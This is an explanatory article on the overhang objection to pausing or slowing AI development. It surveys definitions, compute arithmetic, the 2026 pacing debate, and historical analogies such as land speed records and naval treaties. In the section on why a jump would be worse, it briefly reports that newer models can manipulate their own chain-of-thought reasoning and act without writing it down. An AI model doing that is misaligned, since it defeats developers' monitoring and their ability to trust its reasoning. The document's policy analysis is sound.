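# Compute and algorithmic overhang as an objection to slowing AI development

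## What an overhang is and how the objection runs

In debates about artificial intelligence, an overhang is capability that developers could gain quickly once a restriction or bottleneck goes away, because the other inputs to AI progress kept growing in the meantime. The possibility of an overhang is one of the standing objections to slowing AI development. Suppose the leading companies stop training bigger models for two years. Chip factories keep running, researchers keep finding better methods, and when the companies start again they make up the lost ground in a few months. On this view, that sudden jump is more dangerous than two years of steady progress would have been.

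Whether that is right depends partly on politics and partly on how companies build these systems.

### What goes into a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A company makes one by training a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values. During training, the network processes an enormous body of data, and its values are adjusted slightly at each step to improve its output. This requires thousands of specialised chips working together, often for months. The data includes text, code, images and material generated by other AI systems. Developing a frontier model also requires algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the method for training it. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which require additional chips.

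Engineers count the chips' work in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. The total for one training run is its physical compute. That number alone is a poor guide to progress, because a run of a given size achieves more each year as methods improve. Effective compute allows for this by multiplying the two:

E = C × A

Here C is the physical compute used in the training run and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some starting date. If a new method reaches an old result with a third of the operations, A has tripled, and the same chips can do work that used to require three times as many. Data and researchers do not appear in the formula, but they raise A.

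An example with illustrative round numbers shows how a gap opens. If the compute available for the largest training run grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold in an ordinary year. Suppose a rule then freezes frontier training for two years while chips and methods keep improving at the same rates.

| | Compute available (C) | Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Effective compute with no freeze | Effective compute of the best model under the freeze |
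|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one year | 4 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| After two years | 16 | 9 | 144 | 1, with 144 within reach |

When the freeze ends, a developer could in principle start a training run with 144 times the effective compute used for the last model. Two ordinary years of 12-fold growth would have produced the same total increase (12 × 12), but after a freeze it would come in a single step.

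The size of the gap also depends on how the freeze is worded. If a rule capped only the physical size of training runs, developers could retrain at the old size with better methods. They would then get the 9-fold algorithmic gain during the freeze, leaving a 16-fold gap at the end.

### Several meanings of one word

The term is older than the current proposals to restrict AI. In 2010, Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* questioned the forecast that cheap hardware would bring human-level AI within decades, because software might be the bottleneck. Sandberg (2010) noted in *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of their conference talk, that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a matching leap in machine intelligence. Algorithmic insights are rare and come in sequence, so he doubted that 10,000 people working for one year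 could beat 1,000 people working for ten.

If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford, leaving little for more copies, and later progress can go only as fast as hardware grows. If software is the bottleneck, available computing power will far exceed what is needed by the time someone finds the missing insight, so the makers could run many copies at once, or very fast ones. Sandberg called that surplus a "hardware overhang" and concluded that AI which arrives late is likely to arrive abruptly. The modern objection is mostly the same argument, except that in the 2010 version the delay came from scientific difficulty rather than deliberate restrictions.

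*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes a "computing overhang" in which AIs copy themselves across cheap existing machines, soon outnumber people, and perhaps think thousands or millions of times faster. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, made the idea widely known with his book *Superintelligence*. The forecasting group AI Impacts gave the standard definition in *Hardware overhang* (2018), which describes a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time the software does. Without an overhang, AI Impacts added, the first powerful AI would be very expensive to run and would therefore stay rare for a while.

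Some of Bostrom's readers found this hard to believe. In the online discussion *Superintelligence 6: intelligence explosion kinetics*, one of them asked why developers wouldn't already be using a lot of hardware if it is cheap and more of it makes an AI better. This is a good question about an unregulated industry, where developers are likely to buy any surplus that helps. Under a legal limit on training, though, the hardware goes unused because using it is against the rules.

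This brings in a second meaning, the gap between the training runs that developers are allowed to do and the ones they could do. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) defines an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules let them, and measures it in orders of magnitude of training compute. In the example above, the 16-fold gap in physical compute is 1.2 orders of magnitude. The older meaning is still used, though AI Impacts judged in a comment on that post that it had become less common. The two are easy to confuse because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A reader of the same post guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, needed about 10,000 graphics processors for training and about 8 to run. On that guess, the training hardware could afterwards run some 1,250 copies,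 so a sudden jump in training would also bring many new systems at once.

A third use of the word concerns methods. The community site LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* entry, a common reference, describes an overhang as arising when new algorithms exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than old ones. In a slowdown, the overhang would be a stock of better training methods that researchers know about but have not yet used at full scale. This stock is called algorithmic overhang, and the hardware part is called compute overhang, whether the chips sit idle or do other work. Training data can also accumulate. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that if a government made companies use all their computing power to serve customers, human engineers would keep making models cheaper to run, and companies might generate training data early and save it for later.

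The term has so many uses that people often misunderstand each other. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short post from the early 2020s, recommends dropping the term or defining it every time. Its author had asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, and they most often answered that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author argued that this claim means nothing until someone specifies the methods, because with good enough methods a very small amount of hardware would do. The author preferred a definition close to the regulatory one: an overhang exists to the extent that the largest training runs could grow quickly.

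There is also a gap between what AI can already do and what schools, courts, security teams and regulators have adjusted to. Samuel Hammond, whose comments appear in Mowshowitz (2026), *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that AI capabilities have begun to outstrip society's capacity to adapt. Calling this gap an overhang too would be confusing, because a pause would tend to shrink it while enlarging the compute and algorithmic overhang. Institutions would have time to catch up with systems that aren't improving, but unused chips and methods would accumulate.

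### Why the question is live

For years the restriction was hypothetical. That changed on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and a week later the US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) put the number above 1,300 in a press *Statement* supporting it. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. One early tally, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, about 4 per cent of the three workforces combined. According to Axios'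 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society "may need the option to buy time". Because no company or country could risk slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

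A pause stops gains in frontier capability for a time, while a slowdown reduces their rate. "Pacing" is a looser term, which the AI Futures Project interprets as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability get built in a given country or worldwide. The overhang objection, that capability will jump once a restriction is lifted, applies most strongly to a full stop with a fixed end date. Under a limit that rises a little every few months, the potential jump is smaller but still present.

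Positions have changed since July. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called outright for slower capability gains. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Elon Musk backed him. By November the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, saw a fragile consensus for pacing but no agreement on what it would involve. He still thought halting progress and resuming it "in a worse position later on" looked like a blunder, which is a general form of the overhang worry.

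### The objection in five steps

Written out, the objection has five premises:

1. While the delay lasts, the inputs to AI progress keep growing.
2. The restriction ends suddenly, or somebody evades it.
3. Developers can put the stored inputs to use quickly.
4. Fast progress is more dangerous than the same progress spread over a longer time.
5. The added danger is greater than the benefit of the time gained.

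If all five premises hold, the delay leaves the world worse off than no delay would have. Each of the later disputes challenges one of these premises, and the argument as it stands fails if any of them does.

The same premises can be used to argue for a stronger conclusion, that developers should push ahead as fast as they can now so that no surplus builds up. Altman gave that as a reason for OpenAI's speed in 2023, according to *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, which rejects the argument. According to the page's summary of the argument, if the smartest AIs always needed a sizable share of the world's computing power, change would come gradually and people would have time to adapt. Someone can think that a pause would backfire and still think that nobody should hurry.

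The objection's safest premise seems to be that inputs keep growing during a slowdown, but that depends on the policy. A government that restricts chips along with training may face a much smaller overhang when the restriction ends. AI Impacts points out that the objection plainly fails against measures that raise the cost of compute or slow the spread of ideas. Better models also bring in revenue, investment and talent and help with the research itself, so a pause should slow some of the growth that the objection assumes. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, by contrast, would deliberately expand computing capacity during a slowdown.

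A restriction causes a jump only if it is lifted or evaded, however much hardware has accumulated. AI Impacts therefore considers how a restriction ends as important as the limit itself. If a law expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government drops it for fear of a foreign rival, the surplus would become available all at once, whereas raising the limit gradually would release it in stages. Evasion poses a different danger because the surplus goes to whoever breaks the rules.

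How fast developers could use what had accumulated is mostly a technical question. AI Impacts describes two simplified models. In one, a company that resumes training catches up with the level it would have reached without the pause, which in the example is the full 144-fold increase. In the other, it resumes from the old level at the old rate and gains 12-fold in the first year, so the pause delays everything by two years. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not claim to know where. One reason to doubt a full catch-up is that companies learn from each run how to do the next. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a team that had done one of 10^27 the year before. Some algorithmic improvements also appear or help only at large scale, so a team limited to small runs would be slow to find them.

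The argument that fast progress is dangerous depends on what people can do while capabilities are rising. Sandberg listed much of this argument in 2010: society would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the systems safe, and the large prize for moving first would tempt developers to cut corners. AI Impacts adds that time is most valuable late in development, when researchers have powerful models to study and everyone has a clearer idea of what is coming. A jump in capabilities would shorten that period.

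Even if AI development restarts quickly and dangerously after a pause, the pause may still do more good than harm. AI Impacts proposes comparing two years of progress spread over two years with two years of no progress followed by the same progress in an instant. Which is better depends largely on how much alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, requires powerful models. The pause is very valuable if researchers can learn most of what they need from existing models, but if they need stronger ones, they won't have them until the jump and will then have hardly any time to study them.

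## The case that delay stores up a dangerous jump

The best-known statement of the objection came from OpenAI, which wanted to build powerful AI soon. In February 2023 it published Sam Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman asked whether AGI would come soon or late, and whether the takeoff that followed would be slow or fast. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far surpassing human experts. He and many of his colleagues thought an early start with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations. He argued that an early start would probably make it easier for developers to coordinate, and would make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

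This takes Sandberg's 2010 point that AI is likely to arrive abruptly if it arrives late, and makes it a reason for a company to start early, while chips are still scarce.

Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to build the strongest version of this view. They had no connection to OpenAI's leadership and did not fully accept the argument themselves. They granted that a slow takeoff would be even better after a late start than after an early one, since there would be just as much time during takeoff and more time before it, but they argued that a late start makes a slow takeoff harder to achieve. They also assumed that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because safety researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems, and lawmakers, who mostly respond to things that have already happened, have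 something to respond to.

Whether a pause helps depends on how much more valuable time is during takeoff than today. In the discussion below their post, one reader guessed that better algorithms matter about as much as better hardware, so that a pause gains six months now and loses three months later. On that guess, the pause is a net gain unless a month during takeoff is more than twice as valuable as a month today. Another reader thought takeoff time was ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make the three lost months equivalent to thirty today and the pause a net loss. Both the three-month loss and the tenfold value are personal guesses.

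A third reader objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because the technology mostly determines its speed. Companies have more control over when AGI arrives. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a similar point: an AI that needs a large part of the world's computing power might still be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster AIs could follow soon after. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human runs on about as much as a large light bulb, so there seems to be a lot of room to improve efficiency. Starting early uses up the spare hardware, but undiscovered algorithms could still cause a jump.

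In 2023, OpenAI advised starting early and slowing down late, which is compatible with a pause near the end. It expected that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures", and that the most advanced projects might at some point have to limit how fast their training compute grew.

### The dispute over OpenAI's hardware

A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely (2024) predicted that Altman would not get the full amount, but noted that even 1 per cent of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Lovely objected that more chips would enlarge the overhang Altman had said he worried about, and would speed up AI without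 adding any understanding of it.

The hardware drive went ahead anyway. Lovely later put OpenAI's 2025 computing deals at up to $1.5 trillion. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 and had greatly expanded Stargate, which launched with plans to invest as much as $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. *If Anyone Builds It* says this spending revealed the overhang argument to be a "hollow" excuse.

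A reader who works on AI chips made a reasonable reply in the LessWrong discussion of Lovely's article. He argued that chips are dangerous when they pile up unused. If every new chip goes straight into an AI cluster, developers train slightly larger models each time and see at once how they behave. He compared this with a world where investors ignore AI for twenty years while computing gets 256 times cheaper, and then somebody trains a huge network for very little money. Another reader answered that more factories would still leave the world with more chips that could run some new and better algorithm. Extra chips could also make takeoff faster by bringing its end forward more than its beginning.

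They were partly using "overhang" in different senses. If an overhang is the gap between the training runs developers are allowed to do and the ones they could do, a company that buys chips and trains on them immediately creates none. But Altman's 2023 sentence was about how fast AI would advance after AGI, and for that the total stock of chips matters, because a company can quickly move them from serving customers to research. In his sense of the word, the charge of inconsistency holds, though it has little bearing on whether the argument is sound.

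OpenAI's public reasoning has since changed. In February 2026 Altman said he now expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. In September the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. His strongest reason for still training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI. He did not argue from overhang. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found the defence argument circular, since it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI.

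### What happens when a pause ends

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) makes the argument without a company's interests behind it. Belrose wrote it for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, when GPT-4 was the leading model. She starts from the premise that engineers make complex systems safe by watching them fail, fixing them and trying again. In a pause, alignment researchers could test their ideas only on existing models. She argued that before GPT-3 came out in 2020, the field had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and that its theories did little good and some harm.

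That comparison is weaker now, because a pause today would leave researchers with systems far stronger than GPT-4, whereas before 2020 they had no capable models.

Her worry about the restart doesn't depend on it. Most pause proposals, including the Future of Life Institute's open letter, left out chip research because graphics processors have many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement for training immediately. Existing models would also get stronger during the pause, because cheaper chips let them generate many answers and check them.

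These figures describe very long pauses. At the same rate, the improvement would be about 15 per cent after six months and 74 per cent after two years, so a big jump after a short pause would have to come mostly from better algorithms, more chips and more money. The argument is also in some tension with another part of the essay, where Belrose expects a slow takeoff by default because returns to training compute diminish sharply. Diminishing returns would also make the jump after a pause smaller.

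She accepts that a gradual exit would shrink the overhang, although the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. Her main doubt is whether governments would manage a gradual exit. She expects countries outside the pause to start catching up, which would limit how long it could last. The decision about when to end it would become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research, and enforcement would get harder every year as chips got cheaper.

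Critics in the discussion called this a straw man. They said nobody was proposing to pause for a while and then drop every limit. They wanted a stopgap while governments built lasting international rules. One of them agreed that a pause followed by no limits would make a fast takeoff more likely. Belrose replied that her opponents couldn't assume the lasting rules would ever arrive. She also added a note to the essay saying that she thinks a global pause is unlikely and that enforcing one would bring an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny.

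### Why a jump would be worse than steady progress

In the earlier example, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If a company trained a new model every three months, researchers would see eight models in two years, each with a little under twice the effective compute of the last. After a two-year freeze, the first new model could have 144 times the effective compute of the one before it.

Developers often rely on the previous generation of AI to test and supervise the next, and Hadshar and Lintz think this works much better when the steps between generations are small. Experience at OpenAI gives this some support. Pachocki says concrete progress on alignment has mostly been tied to general progress in AI. One example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Reasoning models made that possible, but OpenAI's tests suggest it is becoming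 less reliable, partly because newer models can manipulate their own reasoning and do more without writing anything down. If progress is steady, researchers can see a tool like this weakening and look for a replacement, but in a jump it might stop working all at once.

Heninger points out in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* that a jump after a pause would also give people less time to get used to one level of capability before the next arrived, and that society might lag behind for a while afterwards. A pause would give institutions time to catch up with existing models, but no practice with later ones.

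Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, shares this concern even though he favours restraint. His series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* argues that humanity should build the capacity to slow AI down, but says this could do harm, including through overhangs that hurt "a civilization that hasn't adapted to built-up AI progress". He worries more that restraint could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian governments. Harm from an overhang could occur even if every AI did what its developers intended. For example, a bank whose defences were adequate for the last generation of hacking tools could suddenly face tools several generations newer.

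A technology can spread fast when the things it needs are already in place. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which quickly went from an obscure technical standard to a household name because so many homes and offices already had computers, modems and network connections.

Delay may also bring more developers to the frontier. While the leaders wait, others can catch up, staff can leave to found new companies, and cheaper chips lower the cost of entry. In 2023 Hadshar and Lintz counted only a handful of frontier labs, all of them Western and most of them openly concerned about AI risk, and they thought later entrants might be less cautious. Having more developers at the frontier makes it harder for them to reach agreements and leaves none of them with much of a lead to use for extra safety work.

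This is in slight tension with Belrose's fear that a fast takeoff would concentrate immense power in one or a few AIs. Both could happen if many developers restarted from nearly the same place and one of them then pulled far ahead.

### Which delays the argument hits hardest

Delay is dangerous when it stops some inputs to AI development while others keep accumulating. A reader in the discussion of Lovely's article imagined everything stopping at once, with everyone on Earth hibernating for twenty years and then picking up where they left off. AGI would arrive twenty years later, but takeoff would be just as fast as it would have been without the delay, because nothing would have accumulated.

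The argument is therefore strongest against a short pause that covers only the largest training runs and ends all at once. Such a pause leaves little time for safety work that might make up for the jump, although it also lets less overhang accumulate. The first option in the AI Futures Project's pacing plan is fairly close to this. It is a temporary pause, perhaps enforced by making companies use all their compute to run models for customers. Companies could return those chips to training as soon as the rule ended. The project suggests the pause as a simple first step towards more demanding measures, so the danger depends heavily on whether those measures are ready before the pause ends.

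A long cap on training provides plenty of time, but if chips keep improving, breaking the cap becomes easier and more rewarding every year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where nobody could govern them.

Bostrom lists overhang as one of fourteen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. He does not rank them or give them probabilities. Several of the others, such as secret programmes or development moving to less cooperative states, could make an overhang worse. Others are unrelated to stored-up progress. For instance, a pause might come too early and discredit the idea of pausing, or it might cause a recession.

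Bostrom is more favorable to pauses that come late. In his models, it is often best to wait months or a few years once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. Such a pause deliberately creates an overhang, since the developer has a powerful system and holds back from scaling it up. Bostrom thinks the early part of that wait improves safety more than the same amount of time at any other stage.

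Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead by pausing. The pause ends when a competitor catches up, and since current leads are only a few months, little overhang can accumulate. The overhang argument therefore has little force against this kind of delay. It also has little force against restrictions that hold back chips and algorithms along with training, or against a permanent ban. Those policies raise other concerns on Bostrom's list, especially a powerful enforcement apparatus and the permanent loss of what advanced AI could offer.

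## The case that the danger is overstated

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post written in August 2023 and published later, separates four claims made by people who warn about overhangs. The first is that a pause would do more harm than good because of the overhang, and the second is only that the overhang makes a pause less useful than it looks. The third is that calling for a pause is bad publicity, and the fourth is that campaigners' effort would achieve more elsewhere. Someone who holds the second claim can still support a pause, and the last two have little to do with stored-up chips.

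The post focuses on the claim that a pause would do net harm, which has two parts. The first is that most alignment progress will come from studying models that are close to superhuman. The second is that capabilities would rebound so fast after a pause that, by the time AI reached any given level, researchers would have made less alignment progress than without the pause. The post disputes only the second part.

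### A side effect that has to beat the main effect

The direct effect of a pause is more time before dangerous AI arrives. An overhang is a side effect of that delay, and a pause does net harm only if the side effect is larger than the direct one. This sometimes happens with other precautions. For example, a levee can increase flood losses if people build more houses behind it and it then breaks. But the author thinks the starting assumption should be that the direct effect is larger, until somebody has worked through the details of a particular policy. This assumption leaves those who claim net harm to supply the evidence, but it doesn't establish how big an overhang would be.

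Suppose, as the author does, that capability would normally rise by one point a year for ten years, but with a pause it stays at zero for nine years and then rises by ten points in the tenth. The author accepts that someone might reasonably prefer the smooth path because it gives researchers more time with powerful models. But the author points out that this preference assumes that danger begins at ten points and not at two or seven, that all ten points arrive in the final year, and that what researchers learn from harmless models applies to dangerous ones.

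If danger begins at seven points, smooth progress reaches it after seven years, while the pause followed by a full jump reaches it after about nine years and eight months. Even with the worst possible rebound, the pause delays danger by more than two and a half years, though researchers would have hardly any time with models at the levels in between. A pause is most useful if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during it.

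The speed of the rebound matters too. People who highly value time with near-superhuman models usually expect that period to be short anyway, perhaps a couple of years. If developers needed two years to use up the accumulated chips and methods, researchers would get about as much time with powerful models as they would have had without a pause. They would lose much of that time only if developers used up the whole overhang within months, or a year at most. The author doubts that this is possible, because many improvements depend on earlier ones. That reasoning is plausible, but the post gives no measurements of how long those improvements take.

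### What happens to investment and chip orders

The earlier example of a two-year freeze assumed that chips and algorithms would keep improving at their usual rates. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that this is unrealistic. Frontier progress depends on hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which includes software for managing huge training runs and places where many skilled people work on the same problem. A pause would reduce demand for all three. AI companies would order fewer chips, chipmakers would spend less on research and new factories, and fewer people would enter the field. On this view, a sharp jump would be expected only if a pause held back one input while everything else continued as before.

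The best reply from readers was that this depends on what the government pauses. If it stopped all AI research, only hardware would improve much, and the author would be right. But a more likely rule would stop only the largest training runs, and one reader thought that would leave about 90 per cent of the overhang problem. Companies would keep doing research because existing models already make money, and chip progress depends more on supply chains and expertise than on demand. Investment might even rise, since newcomers could catch up with the leaders before large training runs resumed.

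Another reader estimated that the largest possible training run would grow about 32,000-fold over a three-year pause. The reader assumed three new generations of Nvidia graphics processors, each four times as good as the last, which would make hardware 64 times better. The reader also assumed that algorithms would improve by the same amount and that budgets would double every year. But the two processors behind the fourfold figure came out two years apart. At that pace, hardware would improve 8-fold in three years, and the same calculation gives growth of about 500-fold. That would still be very large, but it assumes that budgets would keep doubling while the biggest runs are illegal, and the two sides disagree about whether they would.

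They also disagreed about the chip shortage of 2023. The post's author took it as strong evidence against a jump, because manufacturers had been slow to expand even in a boom and would be slower still if their biggest customers cut orders. A reader concluded the opposite, because if a lack of chips is holding AI companies back, several years of chip production would remove that limit. Others said that factories take time to build, that Nvidia had little competition and so little reason to hurry, and that it could still sell chips for video games and for running existing models. Since the shortage fits all of these explanations, it is weak evidence for any of them.

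In 2026 Anton Leicht, an opponent of pausing, made a similar prediction about investment in his reply to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a critique of his essay "Press Play To Continue". He expected a pause to reduce the capital spending that the AI industry depends on, hurt developers badly and push some computing power into other uses. This would shrink the overhang, but Leicht still opposed a pause because he thought that many companies and governments would know that advanced AI is possible and would look for other ways to build it, including ways that regulators might not notice.

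The critique instead dismisses overhang on the grounds that progress will speed up so much once AI systems replace human researchers that a stock of extra chips will hardly matter by comparison. But automated researchers run on chips, so a larger stock would allow more of them to work at once and could make that speed-up bigger.

A limit on compute might also push companies to look harder for efficient methods, as a reader of AI Impacts' post on overhang suggested. If some of those methods also worked at larger scales, models could end up more capable once the limit was gone. In the post, AI Impacts had already doubted that companies could shift their efforts this way. It suspected that people who work on scaling up training can't easily move to algorithm research, and it asked why a company that could make much faster algorithmic progress wasn't doing so already.

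### Looking for overhang in other technologies

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, Heninger imagined a worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that lasts five years and then ends completely. To find out how often a jump has followed a pause like this, he looked for other technologies that had progressed steadily, paused because of an outside cause such as a law or a war, and then grown rapidly back to the old trend because their inputs had kept improving.

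He answered "No" to the question in the title after looking at several hundred graphs. He drew on 21 AI Impacts case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, most of which record both cost and production over time.

The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work, and apart from a new record in 1947 it made little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record rose rapidly for two years before stalling again just short of the pre-war trend. Even the most expensive record-breaking cars cost only tens of millions of dollars, and Heninger thinks somebody might have put a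 jet engine in a car sooner if the record had mattered more.

The graph for optical cables looks even more like an overhang, with a clear pause and a full recovery, but the pause had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one major change, while the fourth needed three that only worked together, so it arrived late and brought a bigger improvement. Particle accelerators also progressed in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and then found another. These cases show that progress can be uneven without anyone holding it back from outside.

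Heninger also considered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industry in general became more efficient during those years, and other countries kept making alcohol, so American producers might have been able to restart with much lower costs. He couldn't find comparable prices from before and after the ban, but Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

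He offers several explanations, which he calls more speculative than the search itself. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted all experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the ban after a conference at Asilomar the following year, and the rules are still stricter than before the ban. A ban also ends the excitement that brings money and people to a new technology. Investors might come back quickly, but people who have changed careers would take longer. A ban can also slow progress on a technology's inputs if the technology makes up much of the market for them. AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors, whereas racing cars are a negligible part of the market for jet engines.

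Nuclear power is an example of how rarely people expect a technology to catch up fully after a slowdown. American reactors were getting cheaper to build in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power argue that lighter regulation could make reactors ten times cheaper, which would bring costs back to where they were before the rules tightened. If the 1960s trend had continued, reactors would now be about a million times cheaper than they are. Heninger agrees that the trend would probably not have lasted that long, but he notes that even the optimists don't predict that costs will return partway to it.

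### The naval case, and the difference that chips might make

A reader then suggested warships. The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 led to limits on battleships, and after the treaty system ended in 1936, several countries built ships quickly. Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies between 1865 and 2011. The figures seemed to show catch-up growth for the US navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers.

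A naval history writer persuaded Heninger not to trust the figures on navy size. They mixed warships with support vessels and active ships with reserves, and some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger concluded that no available dataset for the period was accurate enough, and that a navy's size mostly reflects the international situation anyway, but he didn't change his overall view.

The reader who suggested the case argued that aircraft carriers mattered more than total tonnage. Aircraft had improved a great deal while the treaties limited shipbuilding. He counted a small escort carrier as 30 per cent of a full-sized one, and calculated that the American fleet grew more than eightfold, from 7.3 carriers at the start of the war to 61.2 in 1945. The naval writer replied that the United States built those ships because it was at war, and that with neither the treaties nor the war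 it would have had at most thirty full-sized carriers in 1945.

That makes the carriers weaker evidence that a treaty causes a jump when it ends. They do show how quickly a rich country can expand when it suddenly wants to and has factories and designs ready. If a military crisis ended a pause in AI, governments might spend far more on AI than they did before the pause. Heninger's explanation about lost investors and interest would not apply in that case.

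Most of the graphs he looked at had no pause with an outside cause. They are evidence that such pauses are rare, but they can't show whether one leads to catch-up. He doesn't say how many of the outside pauses he found led to ordinary growth. In the land speed case, where an input clearly kept improving for other reasons, there was a burst of rapid progress.

A reader of the AI Impacts blog argued that AI may differ from most technologies, where the bottleneck is research on the technology itself and a ban stops that research. The bottleneck for AI may be compute, which will get cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier training.

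AI Impacts suggests a thought experiment about how good a model would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018 with as much compute as OpenAI later used for GPT-4. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute was the main thing holding AI back, and a stock of cheap chips could produce a large jump in capabilities. If it would have been much worse, developers also lacked methods and experience, and a pause would delay some of those too.

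Graphics processors improved for years when most buyers wanted them for games, so they would probably keep improving during a pause. At the historical rate that Belrose cites, a fixed budget buys about a third more computing each year. Faster growth depends on people spending more, and much of that spending comes from AI companies. Falling prices alone are therefore a reason to expect only a modest overhang from a short pause. A large overhang would require customers to keep buying AI chips in growing numbers during the pause.

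### When going faster now would slow things later

Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, pointed out that the argument for starting early, which OpenAI had also made, holds only under a certain condition. He was writing about transformative AI, usually defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

Gloor divides the growth of training runs into two phases. In the first, runs grow because developers spend more and computing gets cheaper. In the second, the leading developer already spends as much as it is willing to, so runs grow only as fast as hardware improves, plus a little from general economic growth. Faster progress now slows takeoff only if transformative AI arrives in the second phase. If it arrives in the first, developers can still increase spending rapidly, and faster progress now mostly brings the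 danger forward.

Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run costs $1 billion and nobody will ever spend more than $100 billion. Suppose also that, ignoring better algorithms, transformative AI needs 1,000 times today's compute. Without a pause, developers soon raise their spending a hundredfold to the $100 billion limit. They then have to wait about eight years for compute to get ten times cheaper, and AI improves gradually while they wait. If a rule instead holds spending at $1 billion for those eight years, compute still gets ten times cheaper. When the rule ends, a developer can spend $100 billion and make the whole thousandfold jump at once, so the overhang objection is right in this case.

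If transformative AI needs only 50 times today's compute, developers can reach that by spending more, without waiting for better chips. Hurrying now would not make the final stage of development slower, because they would build transformative AI before reaching the limit on what they can spend.

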